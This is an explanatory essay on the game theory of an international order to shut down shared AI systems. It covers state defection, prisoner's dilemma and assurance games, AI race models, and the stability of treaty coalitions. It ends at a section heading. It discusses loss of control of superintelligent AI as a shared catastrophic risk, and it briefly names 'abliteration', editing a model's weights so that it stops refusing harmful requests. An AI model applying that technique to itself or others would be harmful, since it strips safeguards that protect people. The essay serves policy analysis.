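# The Game Theory of a Coordinated AI Shutdown When Some States Can Defect and Profit

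## What it means to order a shared AI system shut down

A shutdown order is an agreement or decision that binds several states to stop running and developing a given AI system. No such order existed in December 2026, though governments and companies had begun to argue openly about slowing the most powerful systems. Any binding halt would face an old problem in international politics, which is that a state could gain money and power by continuing while the others stopped. Running or developing the system while others halt, openly or in secret, is defection.

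A shared AI system is a large AI model that several states depend on, whether a single host serves it, several states operate it together, or many parties hold copies. A developer trains such a model by passing enormous amounts of data through a network of numbers and adjusting those numbers until the network performs well. The final numbers, called weights, are stored in a set of computer files. Anyone who has these files and enough specialised chips can run the model, while everyone else depends on somebody else's computers.

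### What an order could require

An order could require states to stop training successors to the system, to stop running it, or to destroy its weights or lock them away. None of these implies the others. A model can keep running after work on its successor has ended, and its weights can remain on disk after every server has stopped running it.

A state loses little on the first day of a halt to training, because its existing models keep earning money. The loss grows each month as the state forgoes better models and loses standing relative to anyone who keeps training, but this applies only to the few states whose companies train large models. A state that buys all its AI from abroad gives up almost nothing by agreeing not to train. It is also hard to define what counts as training a successor. When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, they had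 no agreed standard for it. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, raise several candidates, including the capabilities of the models, the allocation of computing power, and the division of a company's resources between serving current models and building new ones. A state could respect a limit on one of these measures and compensate on another.

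Switching the system off immediately hurts users as well as makers. Every firm, hospital or ministry that has built its work around the model has to find a substitute or go back to older methods. The state can undo the damage, though, since it still has the weights and can restart the servers when the order ends. The order also has to cover the developer's own offices, because a company can withdraw a model from its customers and go on using it internally. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that a group of governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, the developers promise mechanisms to shut models down "including during training and internal use" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

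A state that destroys the weights loses what it spent on training and must spend much of that again to restart the system if the order later lapses. It would still have its engineers, code and data, so destroying the weights achieves little unless training stops too. Locking the weights up, for instance under keys that several governments hold jointly, is cheaper because the state keeps a claim on the asset. Either way, a state that complies risks being overtaken by one that hides a copy. The copy costs almost nothing to keep, and its owner can resume operation while everyone else is still retraining.

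### Who is able to defect

When one host state serves the model, users abroad reach it through the developer's data centres and don't hold the weights, so the host's government can cut everyone off. The United States demonstrated this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company announced the same day that it was removing both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's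 advanced AI models* (2026).

This was one government's decision about one company, made without an agreement with any other state, but it still shows who holds power over a shared system. Anthropic described the order as the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and other governments whose citizens used it could not control whether it stayed on. Nor could they be confident about the motive. Fortune (2026) reported that some observers saw the directive as further punishment of Anthropic, which had earlier refused terms that the Pentagon wanted. The directive covered only foreigners, so a host that could separate its own citizens from other users would have been free to cut off the rest of the world and keep the system for itself. Only the host state can defect by continuing to run a hosted model. Other states would have to build a rival or try to steal the weights.

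When states operate an AI system jointly, they share control over shutting it down. Whether one of them can defy a shutdown order depends largely on how the model's weights are stored. Suppose three states fund a model together and run it on chips in all three territories. If each site holds a complete copy of the weights, any partner can ignore the order and continue alone. If the weights are encrypted and the keys divided among the partners, none can run the model without the others, so a defector would have to copy the weights out before the order came. Current proposals for joint operation are more modest. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants suggested shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give poorer countries basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks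 worldwide* (2026). Such pools would share the hardware but leave open who holds the models that run on it.

A shutdown order is hardest to enforce when a model's weights have been copied. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and once the files are on thousands of machines, nobody can recall them. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised only to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's servers. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, while affirming the benefits of open release for research and safety. Any state, company or criminal group with enough chips can defect by continuing to run a copy. A government may even defect through inattention, by signing the order and never checking what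 its own data centres are running. To halt a widely copied model, governments have to target the machines that run it, since large models need many chips and chips are easier to find than files.

### What a defector gains

"Profit" here means several kinds of gain. The most obvious is current revenue from customers' subscriptions and fees. Productivity usually matters more to a state, because the firms that use a model may gain far more from it than its developer earns. That benefit spreads widely. For example, Anthropic has announced that the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

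Military advantage is measured against a rival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the case for keeping it in November 2026, arguing that American laboratories had to hold their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An official who holds this view will count a halt as a loss of security, even if it costs little money.

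States that keep their AI systems running can also gain business from states that halt. When a state switches off a popular system, its customers look for another supplier, and chips, investment and skilled staff may follow them abroad. This shift is called leakage. The June episode hints at how close the substitutes can be. When it contested the order, Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. The company had an interest in saying so, and it was referring to one narrow skill, finding flaws in software. Where the claim holds, users who lose one model can switch to another.

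A state that keeps the system running gains revenue and productivity whatever its rivals do. If its rivals shut down, it also gains the market they abandoned and a military lead, so it has more to gain from disobeying when other states comply more fully.

### Players, payoffs and the four letters

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The parties are called players. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, not just money.

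Suppose two bakeries on the same street agree to close on Sundays. If both keep to the agreement, regular customers buy their bread on Saturday, neither bakery pays Sunday wages, and each makes 1,000 euros a week. If only one opens, it takes the Sunday trade and some of its rival's regulars, so it makes 1,200 euros and its rival makes 500. If both open, they split about the same total trade as before, pay an extra day's wages, and make 800 euros each.

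| | The rival closes | The rival opens |
|---|---|---|
| **You close** | H: 1,000 | E: 500 |
| **You open** | D: 1,200 | N: 800 |

The letters in the table stand for a state's payoffs under a shutdown order. D is its payoff when it defects alone, H when all states halt, N when none halt, and E when it is exposed because it halts while its rival runs the system.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If your rival closes, your best response is to open, since 1,200 beats 1,000. If your rival opens, your best response is still to open, since 800 beats 500. A choice that is a best response to everything the other player might do is a dominant strategy, and here opening is dominant for both owners. Both therefore open and get 800 each, although they would get 1,000 each if both closed. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician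 John Nash, because each player's choice is a best response to the other's and neither gains by changing course alone. As this case shows, an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Game theorists call a game with this ranking of payoffs (D, H, N, E from best to worst) a prisoner's dilemma.

The game changes if each owner values a free Sunday at 250 euros. Closing is then worth 1,250 euros if the rival closes and 750 if the rival opens, while opening is still worth 1,200 and 800 in those cases. Each owner's best response is to do whatever the rival does, so neither strategy is dominant. There are two Nash equilibria, one with both shops shut and one with both open, and which one results depends on how far each owner trusts the other. This is an assurance game, with the ranking H, D, N, E. For states, the free Sunday corresponds to safety. A government that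 believes the system is dangerous enough may prefer a general halt to running the system alone, because it would share in any disaster the system caused.

The street also illustrates a public good, which is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. If every shop closes on Sunday, the neighbours get a quiet day. A single shopkeeper who opens gets most of the quiet and the takings too. Protection from a dangerous AI system is also a public good, because it reaches states that gave up nothing for it. It may be easier to lose than the quiet, however. In Leicht and Singer's discussion, Leicht warned that if even one major developer refused to slow down, "we still face almost as much risk". He was talking about companies and offered no estimate, but if the same is true of states, the first serious defector removes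 most of the benefit of a halt.

Treating a state as a single player is a simplification, because a government's payoffs may differ from those of its industry or its public. When company heads asked for a slower pace in September 2026, for example, President Trump indicated that he was not interested. The simplification is tolerable for a shutdown order because the order binds governments, which are responsible for what happens on their territory.

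### The diplomacy of late 2026

Apart from a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, which binds nobody, governments in late 2026 were discussing how to talk about AI, test it and warn one another. The United States and China, the two states that matter most to any halt, agreed in September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the summit as bringing no major breakthroughs and the Chinese statement as light on details. Such a channel lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but it does not oblige either to switch anything off.

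Neither government had shown much interest in a halt. China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed the American companies' appeal for a slower pace as "fearmongering", although Singer, in the Carnegie discussion, thought this position might change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. By October, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was saying that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Such rules could still allow every system to run at full speed.

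The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Dutch government's text lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies the next day. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The developers promised to have a way to shut their models down, but the signatories set no shared limit on risk, so the declaration doesn't specify when the developers must use it.

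Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the outlet is a news aggregator and the Reuters report of Bessent's account mentions no such deal. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the dispute over chips remained open. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi urged the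 two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for the most. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In Barbados on 23 November he called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States would need such methods to police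 a shutdown order, but adopting them would not commit states to shutting any system down.

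## When halting pays: the game between two states

A common objection to any shutdown order, that every state will race whatever the others do, holds only if each state would rather run the system both when its rival halts and when its rival runs. That preference depends on what running earns and how much danger it adds. With two states, the arithmetic is short enough to do in full.

### One example, four games

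Suppose each state values its survival at 100 and gains another 5 from running the system, whether or not a catastrophe follows. A catastrophe would destroy both states, even if only one was running the system. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is zero if both halt, 4% if one runs the system, and 6% if both do. If both halt, each gets 100. If only one runs the system, it expects 96 from survival plus 5 from the system, or 101, while the state that halted expects 96. If both run it, each expects 94 plus 5, or 99.

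The table compares these payoffs with those for three other pairs of risks. Because the two states are alike, four numbers describe each game completely.

| Risk if one runs / both run | Rival halts, you halt (H) | Rival halts, you run (D) | Rival runs, you halt (E) | Rival runs, you run (N) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% / 6% | 100 | 101 | 96 | 99 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8% / 12% | 100 | 97 | 92 | 93 | Assurance game |
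| 3% / 12% | 100 | 102 | 97 | 93 | Chicken |
| 20% / 30% | 100 | 85 | 80 | 75 | Harmony |

At 4% and 6%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Running gets a state 1 more than halting if its rival halts and 3 more if its rival runs, so both run and each gets 99 instead of the 100 it would get if both halted.

At 8% and 12%, the two states are in an assurance game. Each does better by 3 if it halts when its rival halts, and better by 1 if it runs when its rival runs, so the outcome depends on each state's confidence that the other will halt.

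At 3% and 12% the ranking is D, H, E, N. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If its rival halts, a state prefers to run the system. If its rival runs the system, the state prefers to halt and get 97 rather than run it too and get 93. The game has two stable outcomes, and in each of them exactly one state halts. Each state wants the other to be the one that halts, so each has a reason to make itself look unable to stop. If both succeed, neither halts and each gets 93, its worst outcome.

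At 20% and 30%, halting is better whatever the rival does, by 15 points in one case and 5 in the other. This is a harmony game, with the ranking H, D, E, N, so both states halt without being prompted.

The game depends on whether a state gains by running when its rival halts and whether it gains by running when its rival runs. If the rival halts, running adds 5 to the state's payoff but subtracts 100 times the risk that a lone runner creates, so the state gains only if that risk is below 5%. If the rival runs, the danger from its system exists either way, so the state gains by running if a second system adds less than 5 percentage points of risk. The risk when both states run is 12% in both the assurance game and chicken, but most of it comes from the first system in the assurance game and from the second in chicken.

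When two states share an AI system, the benefit of halting alone therefore depends heavily on the source of the danger. If they run copies of the same model and the danger is a flaw in that model, the second copy may add little risk, in which case a state whose rival refuses to halt gains little safety by halting itself. If the danger comes from each state skipping tests to keep up with the other, the second state to run the system may add more risk than the first did.

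When the risk is very low, the game is a deadlock rather than a dilemma. At 2% and 3%, both states get 102 by running and only 100 by halting, so neither wants an order. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar game, in which two players who both develop unsafely do better in every round than two who both develop safely. Only the accumulated risk of ruin makes it a dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 times their chance of avoiding ruin, so developing safely is better for both only if the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%.

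### A moratorium on superintelligence

The example takes the risks as given. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive them from the conditions of a race between two superpowers towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. They argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, so they write as participants in the debate, though anyone can check their formulas. The model has four variables:

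- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, starting from zero at parity. It combines such things as computing power, research progress and the size of the economy.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states bear it, whichever of them built the system.
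- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how loosely a lead in capability translates into victory. When σ is close to zero, the state that is ahead is almost sure to win.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses and still wins always wins safely, while a state that races and wins loses control of its system 15% of the time. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control.

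The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite aggregate data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes this bad, but also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. The model uses the 15% to set both the danger of racing and the speed that a racer gains. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equivalent to 0.15 of capability. When the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

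By comparing expected payoffs, Roussel and colleagues find how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Write r for the 15% risk, q for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and e for the mathematical constant 2.718. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

and in response to a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W ÷ r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

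For two states at parity, where q is one half, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Setting | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

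Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to divide the possibilities into four worlds. In the top row of the table, both states race if C is below 1.59, which is the world of Preemption. When C is 1, lost control is as bad as winning is good, and the payoffs are D = 0.57, H = 0.50, N = 0.28 and E = 0.06, a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in the world of Trust, an assurance game. At C = 3, a lone racer expects 0.33, less than the 0.50 it would get from a mutual pause. If C is above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is the world of Safe Harmony. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap between the states.

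The game between two equal states is not Chicken at these settings. One state racing alone creates a 12% risk of catastrophe, and a second racer raises it only to 15%, because in this model the outcome for everyone depends on a single winner's system.

The results are sensitive to the assumed 15% risk. If racing carried a 5% risk, and a correspondingly smaller boost in speed, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.59 to 2.93, while the threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.86 to 5.16. The model is therefore stronger evidence that the game can change than it is for the specific thresholds at which it does.

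### Why a laggard may race while the leader pauses

Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.3, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both states pause, the frontrunner wins 95% of the time. It could raise this to 99% by racing, but it would then lose control of its own system in 15% of its victories. It prefers to pause no matter how small C is or what the laggard does.

If both states pause, the laggard's chance of winning is below 5%, but it rises to 18% if the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses. Since the laggard expects to lose everything by pausing, it accepts the danger and keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. Both states then face a catastrophe risk of nearly 3%, which the frontrunner did nothing to create. This outcome, called Subversion, means that a leader can't bring about a halt just by setting an example. If the loser received a larger share, with W falling from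 1 to 0.5, the laggard would stop racing at a C of about 1.5.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also uses a strategic model, but in it some laggards do not gamble like this. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

A pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues is also milder than a shutdown. When both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, but does so safely, so two equal states each expect half the prize. Under a shutdown order, neither builds one, and a state that halts gives up its chance of winning. Suppose each state still values a mutual halt at 0.5, but a lone racer now wins for certain. The racer's expected payoff is then 0.85 − 0.15C, and the threshold for a mutual halt rises from 1.59 to 2.33. The threshold rises further if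 states value the halt at less than half the prize.

### What other models assume about risk

This line of work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins the race and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins without a disaster, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

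Two fully hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 face a 50% probability of disaster if neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both know both capabilities, the probability rises to 67%, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. If enmity is 0.5, the risk with no information falls to zero.

Roussel and colleagues' model differs from Armstrong and colleagues' in what states can choose. Armstrong and colleagues give states a sliding scale of safety and find a single symmetric equilibrium somewhere along it. In the newer model, states must either race or pause and can settle at either extreme, which is why trust matters so much more. Roussel and colleagues also let disaster be worse than winning is good and present this as a departure, but the older model's enmity scale can already express it. An enmity of W ÷ (1 + C) describes the same preferences,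 so a winner-take-all race with C at 9 has an enmity of 0.1.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the older model, so that the state with the better score does not always win. They find that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they learn they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Their historical example is the race for the atomic bomb, in which uncertainty about Germany's progress led the United States to favour speed over safety.

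*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. From these it argues against racing, because a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. It concludes that states face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, and that cooperation is achievable. That conclusion depends on how large these dangers are relative to the advantage of winning. A state that thinks racing alone creates little risk can accept both assumptions and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

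RAND, a US research organisation, has published two models that make the condition explicit or extend it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. Getting there first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration is dominant if

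(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4. A shared cost c below 2.4 produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a larger one produces a coordination game in which both countries are better off at the baseline. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is, because the model assumes that the first country to accelerate brings on all of c and the second adds nothing. The model therefore cannot produce chicken or harmony.

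*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND in June, starts with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when the model includes accumulating existential and systemic risks. In both RAND models, shared danger can change the game, though Root also finds much that works against cooperation.

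In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a similar result in a race that unfolds over time. They model two firms but suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, danger grows as the most capable system pulls ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low, and only pacing is when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can be. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader eventually stops and waits while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The follower adds no danger while catching up because only the most advanced system creates risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard might overtake the leader by cutting corners.

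The same two economists also show why it matters which activity an order stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that is already too capable for existing safeguards stays dangerous during a pause in development. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes only from developing the technology further, so firms that stop developing remove future risk and keep earning from what they have built. If development is the only source of danger, states can become safer by halting training and give up fairly little. They give up much more if existing systems are dangerous too, because they must also switch those systems off.

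### The case that a pause is dominated

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes the most developed argument that danger will not stop a race. Suppose two states are close to deploying AGI. Deploying first lowers a state's payoff by 10 and gives it an 80% chance of getting a safe system worth V. Otherwise the system ruins both states, and each loses 100. The state that deploys expects 0.8V − 20 − 10. The follower gets none of V but faces the same danger, so it expects −20.

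The expected loss of 20 appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if the prize V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds 37.5. Between these values, each state rushes to deploy a system even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It widens if the loss from ruin rises from 100 to 1,000, because the lower limit stays at 12.5 while the upper one rises to 262.5.

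A state that believes it is more cautious than its rival has a stronger incentive to deploy. If it thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, its expected loss from following is now 30, and it will deploy for any prize above zero. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the loss from ruin, so the state that most fears catastrophe may be the quickest to deploy.

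The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following and leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. Suppose V is 30, which is inside Tan's suicide region, and the situation before deployment is worth zero. If neither state deploys, each gets H = 0. If one deploys first, it expects D = −6 and the follower expects E = −20. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, each expects N = −13. These payoffs form an assurance game. Throughout the suicide region, a state that trusts its rival to wait does better by waiting too.

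Tan recognises that the starting point matters. He notes that Abraham and colleagues describe countries choosing before a race begins, while in his model the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration is "the default". He is right that shared danger, however great, will not deter a state that is certain its rival is about to deploy. The disagreement is about whether an agreement can change what that state expects. Tan sees support for his result in the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, when warnings about AI were growing louder, but governments would have behaved the same way if they had thought the risk was low.

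Some heads of AI companies have stated preferences that fit an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements come from company heads, not governments, and the speakers gave up nothing by making them.

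*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a forum post, argues against pausing without estimating probabilities. Its author recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. A state that pauses may regret it for ever, because a secret defector could gain permanent dominance, while a state that defects risks only sanctions or strikes, which are painful but limited. A commenter replied that the defector may lose too, if AI systems, rather than any country, end up in control, and that waiting could lower this risk. If defecting could lead to catastrophe, the regret from it is no longer limited, and minimax regret no longer automatically favours it. The author then turned from payoffs to compliance, answering that nobody could verify progress on safety during a pause and that the states most likely to cheat would be the most reckless ones.

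### Whose payoffs, and whose estimate of the risk?

These calculations all treat a state as a single actor with a long view. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party also plays a domestic game, and they give the example of America's four-year presidential cycle. In the assurance game with risks of 8% and 12%, if the danger is spread evenly over ten years and the gain of 5 arrives within four, a government that looks only four years ahead sees risks of 3.2% and 4.8%. It would value both states running at 100.2, slightly more than the 100 from both halting, so it would act as if it were in a deadlock even though the country is in an assurance game.

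States also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk and from other states' estimates. Suppose one government estimates the risks at 8% and 12%, and the other at 4% and 6%. The second will run the system whatever the first does. The first would halt if its rival did, but if the rival runs, it expects a payoff of 93 from running and 92 from halting, so it runs too. One sceptic is enough to prevent a halt, even if the sceptic is wrong and would itself be better off halting. The worried government can't easily persuade the other by announcing its fears, since a state that planned to defect would also want its rival to think the system dangerous.

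*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the team behind Roussel and colleagues' model, argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. The essay also concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk. Polls of Americans are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership believes, and a government may not share its public's worry about AI. One reader of the essay disputed that China is racing to superintelligence, arguing from its policy documents that it mainly wants to spread cheap models through industry. If so, China might readily accept a halt to training but resist an order to switch off existing systems.

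The value of winning is just as uncertain. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" distinguishes an AGI lead that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance from a temporary head start. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

In the models, a smaller prize for the winner makes restraint much easier. When Roussel and colleagues lower W from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls by about half. In Tan's example, if the follower keeps a quarter of the prize, the value at which states rush to deploy doubles from 12.5 to 25. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether halting is in a state's interest, if one expects the winner to dominate the world and the other expects the loser to catch up within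 a year.

### A case in which halting does not pay

In the example with survival worth 100, a rival that keeps running harms a halted state only by making it less safe. A real shutdown order could also strengthen the rival through leakage and a military lead. The payoffs below include these transfers, in arbitrary units. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the losses a shutdown order would cause.

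| | The rival halts | The rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| **You halt** | H: 2.5 | E: 0.6 |
| **You run** | D: 3.2 | N: 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Running is better by 0.7 if the rival halts and by 0.4 if the rival runs, so two states left to themselves both run and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by halting. D is more than three times N because a lone defector takes the business its rival has abandoned. A state will keep halting alongside a halting rival only if something reduces the payoff from defecting by more than 0.7 or raises the payoff from halting by as much.

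## Free riding and partial compliance among many states

In a halt between two states, the threat of the other state resuming helps deter defection. In the last example, a state that broke the halt would soon face a rival that was running the system too, and both states' payoffs would fall from 2.5 to 1.0. This deterrent is weaker with ten states. If one resumes, the other nine may still be better off halting than running the system, in which case the tenth benefits from the safety they provide without halting itself. Economists call this free riding. They have studied it mostly in pollution treaties, but most of the arithmetic also applies here.

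### Agreements that nobody can enforce

No court or police force can compel a state to stay in a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if it suits its members. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how much cooperation is possible under this constraint. An agreement is self-enforcing if it is internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining.

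Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a version that needs very little mathematics. States first decide whether to join. Members then jointly choose whatever gives them the highest total payoff, while each outsider does what suits it best. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, which separates participation (joining an agreement) from compliance (obeying it after joining).

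Suppose ten identical states each run a copy of a dangerous system. When a state halts its copy, all ten states gain 1 in safety, but the state that halts loses 3.5. If all ten halt, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and if none does, each gets 0. But whatever the others do, a state that halts loses 3.5 and gains only 1 from its own decision, so continuing to run the system is the dominant strategy and the game is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

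| Members | Do they halt? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | Yes | 6.5 | – |

Three members would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each by halting, so they keep running. Four members gain 0.5 each, so they halt. If one of the four leaves, the other three resume and the leaver drops from 0.5 to 0, so it stays. An outsider gets 4 by staying out and would get 1.5 as the fifth member, so it doesn't join. The stable coalition therefore has four members. Together the ten states get 26, compared with 65 if they all halted.

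If each halt is instead worth 2 to every state and the cost is unchanged, a full halt would give each state 16.5. The case for an agreement is much stronger, yet the stable coalition shrinks to two. Two members get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each. A third state would get 2.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out. Together, the ten states get 33 out of a possible 165, or one fifth, compared with two fifths before.

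The coalition shrinks because a member stays only if its departure would make the others give up. When each halt is worth 1, members gain by halting only if there are at least four of them, so a coalition of four ends if any one leaves. A fifth member could leave and the other four would continue. When each halt is worth 2, two members are enough, so a third could leave without ending the halt. The stable size in this model is the smallest whole number above the cost of halting divided by the benefit of one halt. For all ten states to be stable members when each halt is worth 1, halting would have to cost between 9 and 10. At a cost of 9.5, each state would gain only 0.5 from the arrangement. Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties can sustain full cooperation among many countries only if there is little to gain from it.

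The model doesn't determine which four states join. There are 210 possible groups of four, and every state would rather be one of the six outside. This makes the decision to join a game of chicken, even though the decision to halt is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Can better rules enlarge the coalition?

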